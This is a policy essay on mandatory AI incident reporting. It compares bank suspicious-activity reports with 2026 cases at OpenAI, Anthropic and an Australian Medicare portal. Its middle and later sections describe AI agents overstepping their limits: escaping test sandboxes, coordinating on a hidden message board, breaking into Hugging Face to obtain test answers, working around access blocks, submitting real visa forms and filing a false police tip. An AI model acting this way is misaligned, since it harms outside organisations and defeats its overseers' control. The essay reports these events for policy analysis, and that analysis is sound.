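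Congress has dealt with this problem for child sexual abuse images. Online services must report the images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, but the statute says they do not have to look for them, though many do. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the centre in the second half of 2025. A similar rule for threats of violence would be legally safer than a duty to search. The drawback is that a company could reduce what it has to report by looking less.

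A duty to report facts about the company avoids nearly all of this. OpenAI could tell a regulator how many accounts it banned for violent activity, how many it referred to the police and what its threshold was, without handing over any conversations. Anthropic could explain how GTG-1002 got past its safeguards. A report on the example theft could likewise describe how an intruder copied a model's weights without including anyone's messages.

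### How a suspicious activity report works

American banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The reports concern customers and other people who may be using the bank for crime. Banks report serious breaches of their own computers to their supervisors under separate rules. The process for a suspicious customer goes roughly like this:

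1. Software or an employee flags a transaction, and the bank's staff investigate it.
2. The bank must file a report if the transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that it involves criminal money, evades the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. A few kinds of case have different thresholds.
3. The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, it must also telephone the police.
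4. The bank may not tell the customer or anyone else involved that it has filed. Deliberately revealing a report is a crime.
5. Federal law protects the bank from being sued over the report, even if the customer turns out to be innocent.
6. FinCEN puts the report in a database that investigators, prosecutors and bank supervisors can search. Freedom-of-information requests cannot reach it.

Detectives and bank examiners use the same filing differently. A detective investigating a drug dealer can search for his name and find his accounts. An examiner can check whether the bank's software works and whether the bank files when it should. FinCEN can fine a bank but cannot arrest a customer. Supervisors can still punish a bank for poor controls despite its protection from lawsuits. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties, partly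 because it had failed to monitor and report many suspicious transactions.

This arrangement would have resolved most of Congress's questions about GTG-1002. Anthropic would have had one place to file its report, and the law would have specified which agencies could read it. A supervisor could also have used the report to question Anthropic about its monitoring while the FBI pursued the hackers.

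### How many reports the police use

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. That was about twice as many as in 2019.

The evidence on how many suspicious activity reports are useful is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Their systems had produced about 16 million alerts in a year, from which the banks filed around 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated from a survey for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws in investigations between 2015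 and 2018.

Both can be true, because the 4% counts only the times when someone followed up with the bank, and an investigator who finds what he needs in the database has no reason to call. The GAO's figure also includes reports of large cash transactions, which banks file whether or not they are suspicious. It counts investigators rather than reports, so most reports could go unread even if nearly every investigator had found one useful at some point. The bank lobby wants fewer duties and the agencies want to keep their database, so a reliable count would help, but nobody publishes one. The GAO was still asking the Justice Department for better statistics in 2022.

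Banks almost certainly file more reports than they would if nobody could punish them for staying silent. Economists call this defensive filing. Előd Takáts modelled it in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), an International Monetary Fund working paper. A bank faces a large fine if it fails to report a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but loses very little by reporting an innocent one. As the fines rise, the bank reports weaker and weaker suspicions, until the police can no longer tell from the reports whom to investigate. Takáts suggested smaller fines and even charging banks a fee for each report. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank supervisors took a milder step by telling banks that they did not have to document every decision not to file.

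### Would the same system work for AI?

Over-reporting would probably be a bigger problem for AI developers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That is more than twice the number of suspicious activity reports that the American financial industry filed in the 2023 fiscal year. Most of the bans presumably had nothing to do with violence or hacking, since Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. But if even one ban in a hundred led to a report, Anthropic alone would file more than 200,000 reports a year.

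A reporting threshold is also harder to write for conversations than for payments. A transaction has an amount, and banks know what laundering usually looks like. A frightening conversation may come from a novelist, someone describing a nightmare, a teenager showing off or a person who is about to kill. If the law punished OpenAI for failing to report the would-be killer but not for reporting the others, OpenAI would report them all. The police would then have received a report on the account OpenAI banned in June 2025 among so many others that they might have given it no more attention than the company did.

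The harm from a mistaken report also differs. An innocent bank customer will usually never notice a report that sits unread in a database. A mistaken report of violent intent may bring armed police to someone's door, so OpenAI's point about distress deserves more weight than its timing suggests, even if it was also convenient for the company. People tell chatbots about their mental health, marriages and worst thoughts, and some of those who most need help would stop asking for it if they believed the police might be reading.

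Applying banks' secrecy rule to AI developers would make this worse. Anthropic currently tells users when a government asks for their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. A bank must not tell customers that it has reported them. Such secrecy makes sense while detectives are watching a suspect, but under a broad duty to report misuse, police would hold records of many innocent people's private conversations, and those people would have no chance to correct them.

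Police referrals also have a weaker constitutional basis than banks' reports. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in records held by their banks. Chats with an AI model look more like private letters, and a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment protects the contents of e-mail held by a provider. Nobody can be sure which comparison the courts will prefer. The problem is smaller in a case like GTG-1002, because the amendment does not generally protect foreigners acting abroad. However, a developer may not know at first where its users are.

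Parts of the banks' system are worth borrowing, including the protection from lawsuits, but it would be a mistake to copy all of it. If users could not sue a developer for making an honest report, the developer would have less reason to wait until a threat is beyond doubt. The law could attach the same protection to a narrow duty to report credible threats to life that a company has already found, with no duty to search for more. These reports should go straight to the police, because thirty days is a long time when someone is planning a shooting. But even a report that slow would have reached the RCMP months before the attack in Tumbler Ridge.

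Shared access suits organised hacking better than it suits threats by individuals. Hacking campaigns are far fewer, and a single report could give the police and intelligence agencies the technical details they want and show a regulator how the hackers got past the safeguards. For threats by individuals, the regulator has little need to read the conversations. It could learn more from regular figures on how many users each company flagged, how many it referred and how many the police considered worth following up. It could also have a right to inspect a sample when the figures look odd.

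Any central collection of AI misuse reports would need better protection than FinCEN gave banks' suspicious activity reports. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports, and a FinCEN official went to prison for leaking to a journalist. Those reports embarrassed banks and exposed their customers. Leaked reports on how people had tricked AI models would also help other attackers.

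## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, and the federal response

With the hackers that Anthropic caught and the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, the companies were deciding whether to report customers. In July 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to say about its own models. During a test of their hacking ability, a large group of its AI agents escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted version, and on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

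### Who told whom

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

- 11 to 13 July: The agents run code on Hugging Face's live systems and download four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it. It doesn't know whose agent it was, and it has already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
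- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nobody connects this with Hugging Face yet.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contact the company. Hugging Face has already replaced two of the same credentials, and the companies realise that they are probably investigating the same attack.
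- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible.
- 5 August: At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI discloses that the agents had coordinated through a message board.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its 37-page report. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, publish a 91-page analysis.

A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its own models were behind it. For part of that week, it had been asking Hugging Face about the attack as a worried customer. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the discovery and told the public the next day.

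Hugging Face is the only party known to have gone to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* does not name the agency it contacted. In describing its initial response, OpenAI mentions Hugging Face, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, the two research groups and JFrog, whose software it used in the test environment. It does not mention the FBI or any other part of the government, though it may have spoken to officials without writing about it.

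Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

Hugging Face also needed technical help. Its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands. The team switched to an open-weight model that it ran itself. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. If there had been a government agency with its own analysts and tools, and Hugging Face had known to call it, the agency could have offered this sort of help within hours.

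### What the first statement left out

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's description of the other as "even more capable". OpenAI said the agents had escaped a sandbox and gone to Hugging Face for answers to the test. According to The Record, OpenAI did not say what data they had accessed, how long they had been inside before anyone noticed, or which software had the flaw that let them out.

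The missing facts came out over the following five weeks. OpenAI added in updates that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other companies' services. Dubach followed these updates on his blog in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. In its August report, OpenAI explained what the agents had taken and described warnings that went back to May.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers.

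Because seven hundred agents shared stolen credentials and divided up the work, the incident was a security problem for every company on the internet, not just a containment failure like a single agent slipping out of a test. Defenders had to wait until August for the details.

The table gives a rough estimate of how each kind of report would have done.

| Fact | Police file | Short statutory notice | Regulator that can demand documents |
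|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models carried out the attack | Probably, from Hugging Face's records | Yes | Yes |
| What the agents took | Yes, from the victim | Perhaps in a sentence | Yes |
| How many agents took part, and how they coordinated | Only with OpenAI's internal records | Unlikely | Yes, if it had staff to read the records |
| The warnings OpenAI had before July | Only if prosecutors suspected recklessness | No | Yes |
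| Whether OpenAI's repairs work | No | No | Yes, through a later inspection |

Investigators could probably have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, since Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, and they could have obtained the rest with a warrant. But federal hacking law mostly targets people who break into computers on purpose, so investigators would have had little reason to continue if they decided that nobody at OpenAI had meant to do so. They would not normally have published their findings either. If prosecutors had argued that OpenAI was reckless, the earlier warnings would have been their best evidence. OpenAI's lawyers would then have had good reason to advise the company not to discuss those warnings, and OpenAI might never have published the most useful part of its report.

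A short notice would have achieved even less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the state AI laws required OpenAI to report the breach. They add that the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. OpenAI published more than that on 21 July.

Arnold and Llerena also say officials would need to know whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, how long it took to detect the breach, what pressure the test had put on the models, and what would have to change before the tests restarted. They want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often can't tell which details they need until something has gone wrong.

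OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August report, so voluntary disclosure worked better here than its critics might have predicted. But OpenAI had less choice than it might seem, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have been hiding the culprit's identity from a victim that was trying to find it.

OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. According to Fortune (2026), it asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The earlier warnings all came before 7 July. OpenAI described them candidly in its own report, but the independent reviewers did not check that account. A regulator would not have had to limit its review to those dates.

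### The warnings OpenAI had

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. Other agents were using credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the employees on call advised that it did not need to stop. The test continued until a server failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

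OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. It also accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

These events are a good test of whether companies should have to report near misses. If OpenAI had reported on 5 July, a regulator would have had less than a week, including a weekend, and few regulators could have understood the problem and intervened in that time. A report in late May would have allowed more than six weeks. The regulator might still have done nothing, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the team had seen and explain it to a senior person who signed the report. That alone might have alerted people who could stop the tests to the message board.

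The Frontier Model Forum's worry about trivial reports applies here too, because agents in training constantly try things they aren't allowed to do, and nobody wants a report of every failed attempt. But a rule could exempt failed attempts and still require a report when agents take control of a company's server or get onto the internet against the company's wishes.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

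Nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic announced similar incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests in which they were supposed to attack practice targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

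Anthropic found the three intrusions by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything. In September, a wider search found a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that the first review had missed a separate batch of records.

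This is a problem for any system that relies on victims to call the police, because victims can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. Only Anthropic could have reported these cases, and it didn't know about them until it searched its test records. Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searched would never have missed a deadline. A regulator could address this by requiring regular searches, which is harder for police to do when they have no specific crime to investigate.

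Anthropic gave METR more freedom than OpenAI did. Anthropic says the agreement lets METR read records from outside the period of the intrusions and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The investigation was to run for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. These terms are close to what a regulator would want, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily, and another developer could refuse.

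In late September Anthropic found more incidents, including some that involved the government. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Anthropic's models filed one application in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

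Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, claiming to recall seeing "someone matching the description in the area". The tip ended up in the site's spam, and nobody passed it to investigators.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, the State Department on 8 October and the White House on 9 October, and published a report late that same day. It had discovered the incidents at least a week before it told any of them, and nearly twelve weeks passed between the false tip and the call to the police. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

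The Philadelphia police were an unusual recipient because they were the affected party and also investigate false reports. In Pennsylvania, it is a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give the police false information. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a model counts as a person, or that an Anthropic employee knew about the tip.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that some of the affected organisations had asked it not to name them. Anthropic was probably right about the impact, but the White House acted because of the twenty unusable visa forms, which matter much less than a break-in at Hugging Face.

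### The White House says reporting is "not optional"

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force five days before Anthropic's October report ("super intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head and lists three other leaders: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

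On 9 October the Force gave Axios a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It said that companies had to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional." Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

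The legal basis for this is hard to find. The Force cited no statute but referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which seems to mean the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". CBS News describes commitments to internal evaluations, outside audits, reviews by company boards and regular meetings about safety standards, but no promise to report incidents. The Force was also addressing every AI company, including those that hadn't signed the accord. American officials generally can't create a legal duty without authority from Congress, and they usually have to issue a formal rule.

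Eight days later, Clayton more or less conceded that reporting was not already mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he gave the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

The statement is also vague about how a company should comply. It does not name an office that receives reports. The deadline is "immediately", but it is unclear whether that means after a company first suspects an incident or after it has confirmed one. Curi and colleagues could find no enforcement mechanism or penalty. The Force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", yet Anthropic had just waited more than a week to contact the Force.

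The Force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public. That makes sense for a false murder tip but would be risky for the theft in the example. A proper rule would separate a prompt confidential report from a later public one.

Developers may obey anyway, because they want government contracts and favourable policies, and few would want a public dispute with the White House over a hidden incident. But this pressure depends on who is in office and which companies they favour, and a company can't check in advance what it is expected to report.

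### What followed by mid-November

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Michael to design a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. The following day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives advice on handling incidents during training and testing. All ten of its practices are voluntary, including the ninth, "Notify Government", although the White House had said a week earlier that notification was not voluntary.

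The document's definitions may prove more useful than its advice. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. By that definition, OpenAI's agents had probably caused several control incidents before they reached Hugging Face. The document defines near misses separately.

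However, the definition does not cover the example theft. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that in a control incident the AI system causes the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An intruder who copies a model's weights is attacking the model, so the theft would count only as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If Michael based a reporting rule on the new definition alone, a developer would have to report a model that filled in a visa form but would not have to report the theft of a model's weights.

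The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force will be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force's founding memorandum is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, not accidents in testing. Even so, a developer that reports an accident to the White House now has to assume that prosecutors may learn of it, and the Super Intelligence Force has not promised to keep such reports from them.

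On 12 November the Force met again. Michael described progress on national standards under which developers would report security incidents, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to get banks, power companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Force has 120 days to send the president its non-binding recommendations, so they are due around February 2027.

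### The FTC and the Senate

Without a reporting duty, officials have been investigating these incidents afterwards. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

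The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and a Senate committee can issue subpoenas, so both can get much more than a short notice would contain. A single senator's letter can't compel an answer, but Hawley could ask in public about the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. However, investigators can only ask about incidents they know of. Hawley began his inquiry about eight weeks after the attack, after OpenAI had published its report. He could not have asked in July about the two organisations that hadn't noticed Claude in their systems until Anthropic announced it.

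The two inquiries are also limited. The FTC would have its strongest case against a developer that had misled people about its security, and it might find it much harder to act against an honest developer with weak controls. A senator can't order a company to fix a test environment. According to CNA, senators were already considering proposals in September, including one that would let the Commerce Department demand evidence that developers were taking precautions.

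The FTC's investigation may nevertheless discourage concealment more than the White House statement does. An AI executive who hid an incident from the FTC today could be charged with obstruction, as Joseph Sullivan of Uber was. That risk lasts only as long as the investigation, and it doesn't extend to executives who stay silent about an incident when nobody has asked.

Ferguson chairs the FTC, which is investigating the developers, and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, to which the White House wants them to report. This could help the FTC learn of incidents quickly and use its own powers to follow them up. But a frank report to the Force may also become evidence in the FTC's case, so a developer's lawyers will probably advise it to report as little as it can.

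## The Medicare intrusion and Australia's planned reporting duty

In June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another of the company's agents broke into an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the government, and the police never opened an investigation. Ministers have since promised a law that would require AI companies to report such incidents.

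### How the news reached the government

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare statistics portal instead.

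OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare intrusion when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched billions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the intrusion. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after finding it.

OpenAI sent the email to a public address for cybersecurity tips. It arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a routine check on Friday afternoon. Staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

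Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He had good reason to be, although the last nine days of the delay were the government's fault. His deputy, Richard Marles, had also met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team knew about the intrusion by then, but it isn't public whether Altman did.

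The wording of the email may also have slowed the response. OpenAI wrote that its model had identified a "security vulnerability", the term an outside researcher would use for a flaw found while testing a website. Services Australia's head of information security then told colleagues that staff were looking into "a potential vulnerability". A reporting form with fields for when the intrusion happened and what the intruder accessed would have made it harder to mistake a break-in for a routine report of a flaw.

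### What the agent reached

According to OpenAI's email, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's code and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or set up a way to return.

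In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a company spokesperson describes the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive", and Marles said the impact was relatively minor. They are probably right, but much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own records. The government had not released its full report by mid-November, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

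Albanese said OpenAI's models might have interacted with three other websites, belonging to the Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Marles called those interactions "entirely normal". That description now seems too favourable, because the released documents describe an unsuccessful attempt to get unpublished data from the Institute.

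The flaw was more serious than the loss of some file names. Anyone else who found it between June and September could have used it to run instructions on a government server. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the ten-hour figure is very inaccurate, four weeks was far too long for OpenAI to know about an open flaw without telling the people who could fix it. The victim's need to fix its systems is a better argument for a short deadline than the government's wish to be informed.

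### Why the police did not investigate

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had begun no investigation or prosecution because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a summary of its written answer in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news article compiled partly with AI. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but gives no legal reasoning. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

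It matters which explanation is correct, because if nobody reported a crime, the government could have solved the problem by calling the police. Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, both knew about the intrusion, and the Prime Minister had described it to reporters. Perhaps officials thought a complaint was pointless, or wanted OpenAI to keep cooperating. Either way, the police were waiting for somebody to report a crime, and nobody else had the job of deciding whether there had been one.

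A call to the police would have achieved little if there was no crime. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, someone who gets into restricted data without permission generally commits an offence only if they meant to get in and knew that they weren't allowed to. A human hacker who did what the agent did would struggle to deny either. But the OpenAI employees who started the agent apparently wanted research on medical spending, and they may not have known what it was doing until weeks later.

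The agent behaved rather like someone with a guilty mind. Albanese said that the portal had kept refusing it and that it "found a way around those blocks". But prosecutors can't charge a model. Although the Code lets a court treat the acts of a company's "employee, agent or officer" as the company's own, "agent" there almost certainly means a person or business acting on the company's behalf, not software.

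Prosecutors could also argue that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, which is another ground for guilt under the Code. If the people running the medical research knew what another OpenAI team had noticed in late May about agents misusing credentials, and carried on without extra safeguards, OpenAI might have a case to answer. But this is speculation, and only an investigation could establish what they knew.

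Relying on the police alone would therefore work worst when a developer's own model causes the incident. Police generally need to suspect an offence before they can get a warrant, so when it is unclear whether there was one, they may be unable to collect the evidence that would settle the question. They also rely on victims to come forward, but Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion for 83 days. A regulator doesn't need proof of a crime, so it could have demanded OpenAI's records.

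### What Australia required before

Less than a year earlier, Australia had decided that it didn't need a special law for AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped earlier proposals for mandatory safeguards and relied on existing privacy, consumer and workplace law. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the plan gave the new AI Safety Institute A$30 million but no statutory powers. Some lawyers approved, including Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School, who welcomed the decision to look for gaps in existing law first.

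*As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025) describes a survey of 64 specialists on five threats from AI. The great majority considered current laws inadequate for all five. The lead author, Greg Sadler, had already concluded that no regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose models. The source is a press release arguing for regulation, but the Medicare case supports his conclusion.

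The closest existing duty concerns ransomware. Businesses covered by the Cyber Security Act 2024 must report a ransom payment within 72 hours, as Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* explains. OpenAI's agent demanded no ransom, so the duty did not apply. The example theft would trigger it only if the thief asked for money and the developer paid.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry for the intrusions. Supporting a reporting law was easy at that point, since the government was already planning one. Still, a general duty would help a developer that wants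 to be open, because its less open competitors would have to report too. The companies' reported support covers intrusions by their own agents and does not necessarily extend to the theft of their models.

### What ministers promised and what the review recommended

The government had begun to change its approach before it knew about the intrusion. In July it announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) presented them mainly as help for artists and rules for data centres. After the Medicare intrusion, incident reporting became one of the main subjects.

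In September Albanese ordered a rapid review of how the government deals with such incidents. His department ran it with the ASD, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others, so Services Australia was helping to review a response it had delayed. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not publish the findings behind them.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents, quotes the parts that matter most here:

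- **Recommendation 3** asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would include misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and intrusions by agents.
- **Recommendation 4** asks it to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses. One example is legal protection for AI developers "and others" who disclose them.
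- **Recommendation 8** asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to the criminal law, in consultation with the federal police and other agencies. The options include criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model.

Accepting a recommendation to consider a measure commits a government only to considering it. Albanese went further when he told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". He also promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly, refuse independent checks of their models or breach other safety obligations. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

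Ministers were more careful about the criminal offence. Burke said that criminal law had to keep up and that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", but he did not commit the government to a particular offence. HeadTopics overstates the plan's progress when it describes the creation of an offence as among the recommendations that the government accepted.

It is not settled who would receive the reports. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a weekly digest from a defence and security think tank, cites an ABC News report from early October that the government wanted companies to tell both the affected organisation and the ASD. The ASD has technical staff and would be a much better first recipient than a public inbox, but it is neither a regulator nor a police force. If it passed each report to the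 new regulator, a company could file once and both agencies could do their jobs. The November announcement did not describe such an arrangement.

It is also unclear whether a company would have to report the example theft. Recommendation 3 names only incidents in which a model does something wrong. Its wording allows for other kinds, but unless the law includes them, the Australian duty would have the same gap as the American definition of a control incident. The government's broader promise of rapid notification might cover the theft, depending on how the law defines an incident.

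### Candour and the threat of prosecution

Since late 2024, Australia's "limited use" rules have given some protection to organisations that are affected by a cyber incident and voluntarily share information about it with the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Mondaq's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Disclosure* explains that the rules restrict how the government can use this information against the organisation in civil or regulatory action. Regulators can still get the same facts through their own powers, and the rules preserve law enforcement functions.

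These rules suit victims, so a developer that lost its weights could probably use them if it did business in Australia. But OpenAI was not the victim of the Medicare intrusion, so it is doubtful that the rules would have protected it. Recommendation 4 suggests similar protection for AI developers, and a parliamentary committee on AI has since proposed extending it to compulsory reports. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the committee's final report, regulators could not use such a report to impose penalties, but they could investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

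If this system had existed in August with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have reported the intrusion by about the 15th. The regulator could not have fined OpenAI based on the report, but it could have demanded the agent's records, found that the agent lacked the usual safeguards, and fined OpenAI for that. OpenAI's lawyers would see little difference between a fine based on the report and one based on the records, because the regulator would have known from the report which records to demand.

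The protection would still let engineers write a frank early account without worrying that a mistaken sentence would later be used against them. But it would give a company little reason to report an incident that nobody else was likely to discover, and Services Australia had not discovered this one. Most of the incentive would have to come from the penalty for staying silent, which would have to be large because the chance of getting caught is small.

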